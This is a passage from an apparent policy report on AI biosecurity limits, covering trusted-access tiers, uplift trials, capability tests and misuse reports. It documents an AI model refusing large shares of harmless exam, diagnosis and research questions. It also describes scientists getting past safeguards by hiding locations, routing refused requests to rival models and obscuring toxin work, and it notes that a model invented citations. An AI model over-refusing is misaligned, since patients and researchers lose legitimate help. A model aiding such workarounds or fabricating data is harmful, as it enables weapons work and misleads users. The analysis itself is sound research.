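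### Dependence

Even if a private company vetted every honest applicant quickly and for free, it would still be deciding who could use the best tools and for what purposes. The Digital Rights Foundation also raised this concern about GPT-Rosalind. Lambert gives a reason to worry even if the company means well. Science advances when many independent people test and build on each other's work, and Lambert argues that this cannot happen inside a single organisation.

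Lambert thinks Anthropic should have set up a programme giving academics and people at non-profits access without the safeguards. Lambert sees no valid reason to refuse them, apart from the company's wish to control frontier AI. However, Lambert was mainly complaining about limits on help with AI research, which Anthropic imposed without telling users when Fable 5 came out. Lambert minded the secrecy more than the restriction. Biology users, by contrast, could see when the system passed their requests to a weaker model.

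The case for exempting all academics does not automatically apply to biology. An academic post doesn't guarantee good intentions or a secure account, and admitting one wrong person could lead to great harm.

The dispute may still have made people more suspicious of other limits. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the secret restrictions had greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

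Developers have their own interests in these decisions. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that Anthropic's biology laboratory had used AI agents to find an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses. The company therefore does research in viral genetics while restricting other people's use of its models in virology. This does not show that Anthropic set its limits to protect its own research, but a rejected applicant could not easily check. Google DeepMind had earlier cited its commercial interests when it restricted AlphaFold 3, its 2024 model of protein structures, according to an essay published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology.

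Open-weight models offer a way out of this dependence, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about the risks of powerful ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, say the result could be regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. The warnings could still be correct, since a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

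Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would take control of the tiers away from developers and have national AI safety institutes or an international standards body publish each tier's criteria and conditions of use. A public body would be less likely than a developer to have a product to sell or a laboratory competing with its applicants. They also warn against using fear of the most capable systems to justify locking down systems that pose little risk.

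Their scheme would be stricter than current practice in that it assigns whole AI systems to tiers, rather than particular subjects or requests, and reserves the most capable systems for vetted organisations and purposes. Anyone can now use Fable for programming or history. If a regulator placed Fable in the top tier, the public would lose access to it for those subjects too.

Public control would also make researchers depend on governments, which can cut people off for their own reasons. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, and the model went offline, as the Cremieux post recounts. A tier run by a US agency might be even harder for the virologist in Taiwan to enter. A more modest reform would leave the tiers with the companies but require them to explain each rejection and allow an appeal to someone outside the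 company.

### Rejecting tiers and widening them

Few of these critics ask developers to abolish trusted access. The anonymous biologist comes closest to making it unnecessary, because the biologist seems to want a public default so loose that a tier would have little left to unlock. The researcher who started the forum thread mainly wants OpenAI to fix the default, and sees the advice to apply for trusted access as a further problem. The PhD student, the virologist in Taiwan and Lambert want developers to admit more people to their tiers. Toh and Jain accept tiers but want someone other than the developers to run them.

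These positions require different remedies. Admitting every qualified scientist would satisfy the PhD student but would not help a patient whose question about a blood test is blocked. A more precise classifier would help that patient but not an unaffiliated virologist. Neither change would address the worry about private control.

Of the biosecurity researchers, Marshall and colleagues answer the charge of blanket restriction most directly. They divide biology into three sets. The first is a very small body of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should share only with a few people who test safeguards. The second is dual-use research with notable potential for misuse, including detailed methods for engineering viruses, which verified scientists should be able to get help with. Models should answer all other questions for everyone, including general questions about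 dangerous subjects.

This plan is narrower than blocking all professional biology, and it gives the developer a specific claim to defend about each set. It also depends on experts agreeing on the boundaries, which Marshall and colleagues acknowledge are partly a matter of judgement. A model with this default would answer the student's coursework questions and help with much ordinary laboratory work. It would still refuse the virologist in Taiwan help with dual-use work, unless someone found a way to vet scientists whose universities have no account.

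## Trials, capability tests and misuse reports on the danger of open access

How much harm strict public limits prevent depends partly on uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without one. Researchers have looked for uplift by comparing people given a model with people given only the internet, by testing what models can do alone, and by investigating suspicious accounts.

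### Trials of written plans

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the plans written with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, and found substantially fewer critical failures in them.

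Anthropic does not say how many people took part, so outsiders can't judge how much of the difference was due to chance. But the result fits a pattern in which newer models seem to help more. A similar experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without AI. In a virology trial of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, the control group scored 0.27 on average and people using the model as an agent scored 0.68, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party transcription of Anthropic's test results. The plans written with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the older Opus 4.6.

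Beginners also gain from AI on other computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models beat both experts and novices who had only the internet on questions relevant to biosecurity.

All of these studies measure what people can write or work out. An attacker would also need materials, persistence and practical skill, which is why Anthropic calls its planning trials imperfect proxies.

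### Novices in a laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic tested practical skill by giving eight people some basic laboratory tasks. Some had Claude and others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, which it took as a hint that a lack of hands-on experience may be a smaller barrier than many people suggest. The test was too small and the tasks too easy to show whether that is true.

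A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks they worked alone in a laboratory run by the research organisation Active Site, on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes fairly close to measuring what open access would do for a beginner.

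The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The table compares the result with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial and what a panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

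One fewer person succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. Surprisingly, almost everyone failed, which matters more than that difference because a trial with only nine successes can't detect much. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Other measures favoured AI. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, against 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

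Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall result as a positive trend without a statistically significant advantage on the main measure.

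The trial probably shows that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months. It is a poor guide to the worst case, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using it as an estimate of one. The participants had one advantage over a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, had to stop after eight weeks, and used models that are now more than a year old.

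### Why better plans need not mean better results

Benchmarks had suggested that the models would help more than this. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to one of the trial's researchers in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026).

Part of the explanation is that a small trial can miss a real effect when few people succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of beginners can produce a workable plan with the internet and 60% can with AI, but only one in ten people with a workable plan can carry it out. AI then raises overall success from 3% to 6%. With 75 people in each group, about two would succeed with the internet and four or five with AI, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. A planning trial would show a large effect, while a laboratory trial would probably show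 none, even though AI had doubled the risk.

Beginners may also be bad at using the models. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

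*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) casts doubt on the once reasonable conclusion that manual skill was the main obstacle and that better models would not change much. The paper reanalyses the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focuses on a task in which people first had to choose the right materials and method, a purely intellectual step, and then do the work by hand.

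In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the task. Many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones, so their failures may not have been due to poor manual skill, as they first appeared to be. The models had often given bad advice about which materials to use. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a method that could work. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original figures.

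If all 60 people who asked for materials had chosen correctly, and had then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have had better manual skills. Still, it matters a great deal whether beginners failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models gave them wrong information. Manual skill takes time to develop, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

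Newer models still struggle with laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. However, one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, similarly found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with laboratory work.

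A large effect in the laboratory would not raise the danger by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Doubling the chance of a pandemic would still be very serious.

### What the models can do alone

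Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds. A model crosses the known-weapon threshold (CB-1 in Anthropic's documents) if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a weapon that already exists. It crosses the novel-weapon threshold (CB-2) if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In its safety report for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as past the known-weapon threshold but just short of the novel-weapon one. On a multiple-choice virology test in which some questions included images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while experts averaged 0.22. On a biological sequence design task, it did better than three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had attempted it. On a test of designing genetic material that would get past DNA companies' screening, it did not reach the lower of Anthropic's two levels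 of concern.

Anthropic's strongest evidence of danger came from an exercise in which pairs of biologists worked with Mythos 5 for two days on a plant disease problem. Pairs of PhD biologists from other fields outperformed pairs that included plant disease specialists. Expert graders estimated that a pair's output would ordinarily take 40 to 95 working days. Several outside experts who tested the model for dangerous abilities said it had supplied work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

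The same people found serious weaknesses in the model. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It invented citations and data, gave overly optimistic timelines, and sometimes carried out a plan after detecting a flaw in it. Anthropic could not test the designs in a laboratory before launch, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from new weapons was low but higher than for any earlier model. It reached the same conclusion on both thresholds for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

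Anthropic's public statements have been less consistent than these reports. In August it said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". In September it made a weaker claim, saying that older models had clearly been unable to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research but that it could no longer rule out such help from current ones. The safety report seems closer to the September wording where experts are concerned, since it places Mythos 5 below the threshold for replacing them.

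If the tests have shown significant uplift, Anthropic can cite them to defend the default. If Anthropic can only say that it can no longer rule out significant uplift, the defence depends on how bad the outcome could be, and a later test that ruled it out would be a reason to loosen the default.

### Checking the developers' tests

The anonymous biologist in the Cremieux post complains that outsiders cannot inspect these tests. The biologist asks what data Anthropic gives the models, what conditions they work in, what they produce and how the company grades the results. The biologist also doubts that a high score on a multiple-choice virology test has much to do with the ability to cause an epidemic.

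Others share that last doubt. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of* criticises a widely used test in which models must find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, because someone planning an attack could look up the correct protocol. Epoch AI considers the virology test more challenging and less artificial. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results, and introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data.

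The biologist could inspect BioMysteryBench, and the Cremieux post reports several faults in its answer key besides the mislabelled mouse data and the missing bacterium described earlier. One question has two equally correct answers because it does not specify which of two numbering conventions to use. Another asks for a species, but the official answer is the name of a strain within that species, according to the database the question cites. In two more, the official answers put the samples in suspiciously neat numerical order, and OpenAI's Codex got quite different answers when it analysed the data. The biologist also objects that Anthropic had an AI model grade short factual answers that a simple program could have checked.

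The biologist found these problems within an hour, but did not check every question and says some of the criticisms may be wrong. The disagreements with Codex are the least convincing, since Codex could have made the mistake.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the post publicly. Its earlier *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* explains a design choice that may have contributed to the errors. Scientists who analyse the same noisy data can reach different conclusions, so published conclusions make an unreliable answer key. According to Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, BioMysteryBench instead removes the labels from real data and tests whether the model can recover facts such as where a sample came from. This avoids arguments about interpretation, but a wrong label in the original data becomes a wrong answer in the key.

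Outsiders helped build some of the unpublished tests. Anthropic developed its virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied the sequence-design task and graded the results. Keeping the questions private is useful because a model that had seen them in training would get a misleadingly high score.

However, these partners work with Anthropic, and a critic could reasonably ask for someone who doesn't. Besides independent verification, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends larger trials with people and new tests of the novel-weapon threshold, developed with third parties. According to the review, the newest automated test for that threshold dated from May 2026. A developer could do all of this without publishing anything dangerous, by letting qualified outsiders inspect the questions in confidence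 and publish only their judgement.

### The scientists Anthropic caught

Tests show what a model could contribute to an attack, but not whether anyone wants that help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the first detailed account from an AI company, and it describes five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons. All five involve working scientists. Anthropic says it is not claiming that they intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

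| Case | Who was using Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virologists on a shared platform, including a project planned for a military research institute | Blocked the requests that prompted the investigation |
| 2 | A researcher planning experiments on bird flu | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A customer of a reseller, seeking a grant for virus research at a state-associated laboratory | Let Opus 5 draft the whole application in about an hour |
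| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme, designing drugs based on venom | Mostly did not intervene |
| 5 | A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme | Mostly did not intervene |

The users hid their locations because Anthropic does not offer its services in their regions, and some also hid what they were doing. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in official progress reports. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos.

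For supporters of strict limits, the report is evidence that the danger is more than hypothetical. Scientists connected to states went to some trouble to get Claude's help with work that most governments would want to monitor. The report also shows the limits of a narrow classifier. Anthropic designed the one in cases 4 and 5 to keep novices from making known weapons, so it did not block experts' work on new toxins. Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

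Yet the people in these cases were all scientists with laboratories, grants and official research programmes, the kind of credentials that usually help applicants pass vetting. Some might have qualified for Anthropic's trusted-access tier if they had worked at similar institutions in a country it serves. They would fail its vetting because of where they are and whom they work for, and a developer can check both without restricting what the public may ask.

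Vetting would have to examine an applicant's institution and its funders as well as the applicant, who may not know what the research is for. Anthropic says the Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a scientist could sincerely tell a developer that the research was harmless.

The report also does not show how common such use is, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It gives no comparable figure for anonymous novices, and none appear in the five biology cases. Few novices may try, or the classifiers may stop them so easily that their attempts are not worth describing. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an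 imminent threat. They support its conclusion that it needs to know who its users are, but Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion because it was opening a trusted-access programme that same month.

### Where blocked users go

Two of the cases show what happens when Claude refuses. In the first, the platform's developer built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other companies, but the operator was back within days. In the second, the researcher turned to older Claude models with lighter safeguards. Anthropic estimates that these gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and much less than its stronger models could have. The block achieved quite a lot in the second case and little in the first because the alternative was weaker. Honest scientists also switch models, including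 one working on a Lassa vaccine.

The alternatives are improving. In Vals AI's tests on BioMysteryBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, scored 64%, slightly above GPT-6 Luna (61%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62%). Those are among the cheaper American models, so these scores do not show that DeepSeek matches Fable. The benchmark also has the faults described above and tests data analysis, which is only a small part of what an attacker would need.

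Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may narrow the gap further. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories have covertly done this with Claude. In its own experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contained little biology, and it did not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but the finding is also awkward for its own position, because strict default limits on biology cannot stop a laboratory from training on Claude's answers about programming.

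The biologist in the Cremieux post argues that, because of Chinese models, regulation would delay access to the most advanced capabilities by less than a year. The post offers no evidence for that figure. Even a delay that short could be valuable if governments used it to improve DNA screening or stockpile vaccines. But if the figure is right, a developer would have to keep showing that its newest model was well ahead of the alternatives, because restrictions on older models would soon prevent very little.

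### Novices, experts and states

The trials of plans and the Active Site experiment are mainly evidence about novices. They support blocking help with known weapons, because current models are better than those in the trial and a mistake could do great harm. They give much less support to blocking research in general. Anthropic treats Opus 5, which answered the questions Fable 5 blocked, as past the known-weapon threshold too. Yet anyone could use Opus 5 for much of biology, with safeguards aimed at a narrower set of requests than Fable 5's. Anthropic evidently thought those safeguards were enough to keep a novice from making a known weapon, so it needs another reason for Fable 5's broader default restrictions.

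That reason has to be the help AI gives experts. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. This is plausible, since an expert can recognise a bad answer and already has the manual skills that most of Active Site's participants lacked. But the evidence on experts is thinner than the evidence on novices, and consists mostly of short exercises and experts' impressions. There seems to be no published trial of whether AI helps trained biologists do dangerous work in a laboratory. Developers would learn more about the broad default from such a trial, perhaps with a harmless virus and experienced researchers from other fields, than from another test of novices.

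A strict default is most likely to stop malicious experts who have training but no institution behind them, such as a scientist acting alone. A legitimate virologist without an institutional account looks much the same to the developer. None of the trials or misuse reports indicates how many malicious experts there are for each legitimate one in this group.

The misuse report, like the intelligence assessment, is mostly about states, which can use models from several countries and train their own. Blocking anonymous users may slow a state programme, as it slowed the bird flu researcher, but the developer would learn more from checking institutions, watching for resellers and sharing what it finds with other companies. Those measures would be just as useful if the public limits were looser.

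## Measurements of legitimate biology questions blocked

A strict default also obstructs legitimate work. Outsiders can measure part of this obstruction by sending a model harmless biology questions and counting how many it blocks. Most published counts for Fable date from June and July 2026, before Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier.

### Exam questions and diagnoses

An anonymous web page, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, reports a small test from June 2026. The testers took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They put all 120 to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. As a control, they put the same questions to Opus 4.8, the weaker model that handled Fable 5's blocked requests at the time.

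| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5 | Blocked by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

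Opus 4.8 answered every question, so the blocks almost certainly came from Fable's safeguards rather than a fault in the test. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to restore an energy store after hard exercise.

The page's headline figure, that Fable blocked 36% of the questions, depends on the mix of subjects. If the testers had used only the four subjects in which Fable blocked anything, the same 43 blocks would have been 72% of the questions. If they had added eight more subjects like philosophy, with no blocks, the figure would have been 18%. The 36% figure also treats every virology block as a mistake, although Anthropic may have meant the classifier to block virology.

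A more useful figure is the 71% of questions (32 of 45) that Fable blocked across high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine. If those 45 were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 57% and 82%, but they were the first questions in each file, so that range is only a rough guide.

The page also concludes that the classifier blocks introductory biology more readily than virology, but the sample is so small that the evidence for this is weak. Fable answered only four of the 30 questions in those two subjects, all in virology. If the four answers had fallen at random among the 30 questions, all four would have been in the same subject about 10% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided *p* ≈ 0.10). It is safer to say that the classifier hardly distinguished between the two subjects, which fits Anthropic's statement that it launched Fable 5 with almost all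 biology blocked.

This was a single run by unnamed testers, who warn that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time. A larger study followed in July. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 nearly 7,000 questions from eight medical and biological tests and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable refused questions from six of the eight tests.

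| Test | What it asks for | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnoses of rare diseases from lists of symptoms | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) |
| PathVQA | Answers about images of tissue | 71 of 171 (41.5%) |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe answers based on a research abstract | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) |
| MedQA | Answers to US medical licensing questions | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, text | Answers to specialist medical exam questions | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) |
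| MedXpertQA, images | The same, with clinical images | 32 of 400 (8.0%) |

On the four text tests, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused between none and 0.4% of the questions.

Fable refused far less of MedQA than of the MMLU subjects, probably because much of MedQA is about patient care. About 92% of the MedQA questions it refused came from the first stage of the licensing exam, which covers basic science, compared with 45% of those it answered. So it refused roughly 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the others. A medical student revising biochemistry would therefore have been refused about ten times as often as one revising diagnosis and treatment.

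The RareBench result doesn't fit that pattern, because all of RareBench's questions are about diagnosis. Okonkwo and colleagues tested whether their prompt had caused the refusals, since it told the model to act as a clinical decision support system. They reran all 1,115 refused cases with a plainer prompt, and Fable still refused 1,011.

The kind of disease seemed to matter more. Fable refused 99.7% of the cases in a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders, such as phenylketonuria. It refused 49% in another collection, where most of the cases it answered were adult autoimmune diseases. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but the refusals across all the collections add up to 1,011, so the rates probably describe the second run. Fable was also inconsistent within one disease. Of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue,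 it answered two and refused one.

These refusals don't appear to have prevented any danger. Identifying a child's metabolic disorder isn't the kind of work that a trusted-access tier is for, and many doctors would have no reason to apply to one. In the earlier formula, these blocks add to the lost value *V* in a part of biology where coverage is close to zero.

### What a user loses when a weaker model answers

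When MMLU questions were blocked, the testers received error messages instead of answers from Opus 4.8, which could answer all of them. Blocking a question does little harm if another model answers it equally well, so passing these questions to Opus should have prevented almost all of the loss.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, helps explain why experiences differed. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to Opus 4.8 automatically. Customers who used Fable through the API, which lets their software call the model directly, got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback. Okonkwo and colleagues used the API and found no sign of a fallback in any of their 1,945 refusals. According to the article, Claude Code also rerouted requests automatically, but the MMLU testers did not see this when they ran it from a script.

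The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes a large difference to Fable's test scores. On MedQA, Fable scored 79.7% when refusals counted as wrong answers, compared with 95.0% for Opus. If Opus had answered the refused questions with its usual accuracy, the combined score would have been about 96%. On a test of graduate-level science, Vals AI gave Fable 93.2% with the fallback and 55.6% without it.

Exams understate the loss on harder work, because two models that both score about 95% on an exam may differ widely on harder tasks. On RareBench, Opus 4.8 named the right disease first in 27% of cases. Fable did so in 39% of the 104 cases that it answered only after the prompt changed. Those 104 cases may have been unusually easy, so measuring what patients lost would require Opus's score on the same cases.

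Blocks also disrupt long tasks more than single questions. If an AI agent has to complete ten steps and the classifier has a 5% chance of blocking each one, the agent will finish only about 60% of the time, assuming that blocks are independent and that any block ends the task. A false-positive rate that a student would barely notice can therefore make a model unreliable for a laboratory that uses it to run a full analysis.

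### What an 85% fall in fallbacks means

In August Anthropic announced the narrower classifier and said that, in its testing, biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% "across our product surfaces". The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described this as a cut in blocked questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) said on 1 September that medical and biology questions would have 85% fewer "interventions". This is probably the same cut and not a second one, although the September figure came with a set of new models.

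Anthropic counted how often its system switched a user to a weaker model after a biology question. It is unclear whether the count includes refusals through the API, where a block does not always lead to a switch. The count includes both blocks that Anthropic intends and blocks that it regards as mistakes.

Anthropic did not publish how many of the requests were harmless, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from the 85%. The table shows three possibilities, using invented figures. In each, users send 10,000 biology requests. The old classifier blocks 9,000 of them, including every request that Anthropic's rules restrict, and the new one blocks 1,350, which is 85% fewer.

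| | Many restricted requests, all still blocked | Few restricted requests, all still blocked | Many restricted requests, some now missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted requests | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Restricted requests the new classifier misses | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Harmless requests it blocks | 350 | 1,050 | 650 |
| False-positive rate | 3.9% | 10.8% | 7.2% |

The false-positive rate in the second column is almost three times the rate in the first, although the fall in fallbacks is the same. In the third column, the company achieves part of the fall by letting through 300 requests it meant to stop. Anthropic gave no figure for false negatives, so outsiders can't rule out the third case.

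The number of remaining blocks also depends on the starting number. If users sent a million biology requests a week and the old classifier blocked 90% of them, an 85% fall would still leave 135,000 blocks a week. The same fall in the three ordinary MMLU subjects would leave about five blocks in 45 questions, or 11%. Rerunning that test would take little work and would show whether students benefited as much as Anthropic's average suggests.

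An average may also not show who benefits. If patients and students send most biology requests, unblocking their questions could account for the whole 85%, while virologists, whose work the update left restricted, would notice no change.

### Fable 5.1 on research tasks

LatchBio, a company that makes data-analysis software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 on the day of its release in September. It ran the model 10,552 times across its benchmarks, which imitate scientists' analyses, and reported that refusals were the most common result. On TxBench-PP, a set of 100 tasks, the model answered seven. It refused all the longest tasks and nearly all of those on developing treatments.

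Some of these refusals follow from Anthropic's rules. Fable almost always refused work on how viruses escape immunity or how microbes develop drug resistance, which is plainly dual-use. But it also refused to interpret some human genetic data, such as how a person's gene variants affect their response to a medicine, where LatchBio considers the risk less clear.

Fable helped with a lot of routine research. It wrote code to clean up data, chose statistical tests and never refused a task about common laboratory animals, such as zebrafish and mice. The broad default therefore didn't completely exclude biologists from using the best public model. A mouse geneticist may have found it excellent, even though it could refuse to help a colleague study the same gene in patients.

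Outside LatchBio's biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work. In a typical case, it had run four commands and produced about 1,900 tokens (word fragments) before the system stopped it. A researcher may lose that work, so LatchBio recommends enabling a fallback model.

The refusal rate also depended on the software LatchBio used to run the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time through a program called Pi and 16.8% through Claude Code. Two laboratories asking the same questions could therefore have seen very different refusal rates, so no single percentage describes how much biology the model blocked.

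The results are nonetheless compatible with Anthropic's 85% figure. LatchBio tested professional research, most of which Anthropic had said would stay restricted, whereas the August update was mainly for patients, students and clinicians. Together, the two results suggest that the legitimate questions still blocked come largely from the people a trusted-access tier is meant to serve, so the tier's coverage matters more than it did in June.

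### How other models compare

Three benchmarks from 2026 compare how often different companies' models refuse legitimate biology questions, and their results differ sharply. Much of the difference comes from how each benchmark defines a legitimate request.

Marshall and colleagues wrote 144 benign questions for BioTIER, including general questions about dangerous subjects. Most of the 52 models they tested answered more than 98% of the questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* therefore describes the blocking of legitimate science as a failure of a minority of models. Most of these were Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6, which answered 76.3% of the questions, and Opus 4.7, which answered 78.7%. The questions these two refused were mainly ones close to dangerous topics.

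*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) covers only protein design. It has 47 sets of three requests, and the requests in each set ask for the same kind of task with different targets. The first target is an ordinary human protein, the second comes from a more hazardous organism, and the third is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. The wording stays much the same within each set, so differences in refusals should mostly reflect the target.

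*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. An agent could find the hazard only by analysing the data that came with the task.

| Benchmark | What it treats as legitimate | Refused by GPT-5.5 | Highest refusal rate of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | General biology questions, some on sensitive subjects | At most about 2% | 24% (Sonnet 4.6) |
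| BioSecBench-Refusal | Analyses adapted from published research | About 44% | 74% (an Opus model) |
| RefusalBench | Design tasks involving human proteins | 57.9% | 91.5% (Kimi K2.6) |

GPT-5.5 hardly ever refused general questions but refused roughly half of the research tasks. A developer could fairly cite the first result to show that the public can learn biology from its model, and a protein designer could fairly cite the second to show that the model is useless for their work.

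The protein designer's refusals may or may not be errors, depending on whose rules are used. Weidener and colleagues call a request benign if it concerns a human protein with no biosecurity warnings. Anthropic treats molecular design as dual-use for Fable regardless of the protein, so blocking the same request would be correct under its rules. Wintermute and colleagues avoid this problem by saying that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that refusals show only how strict a developer has chosen to be.

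The results for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, also look odd. It refused 95% of the riskiest requests in RefusalBench but fewer than 30% of the risky questions in BioTIER, and it answered nearly all of BioTIER's benign ones. The subject matter and the way each team connected to the model may each explain part of the gap, so the model's place at the top of the RefusalBench column is doubtful.

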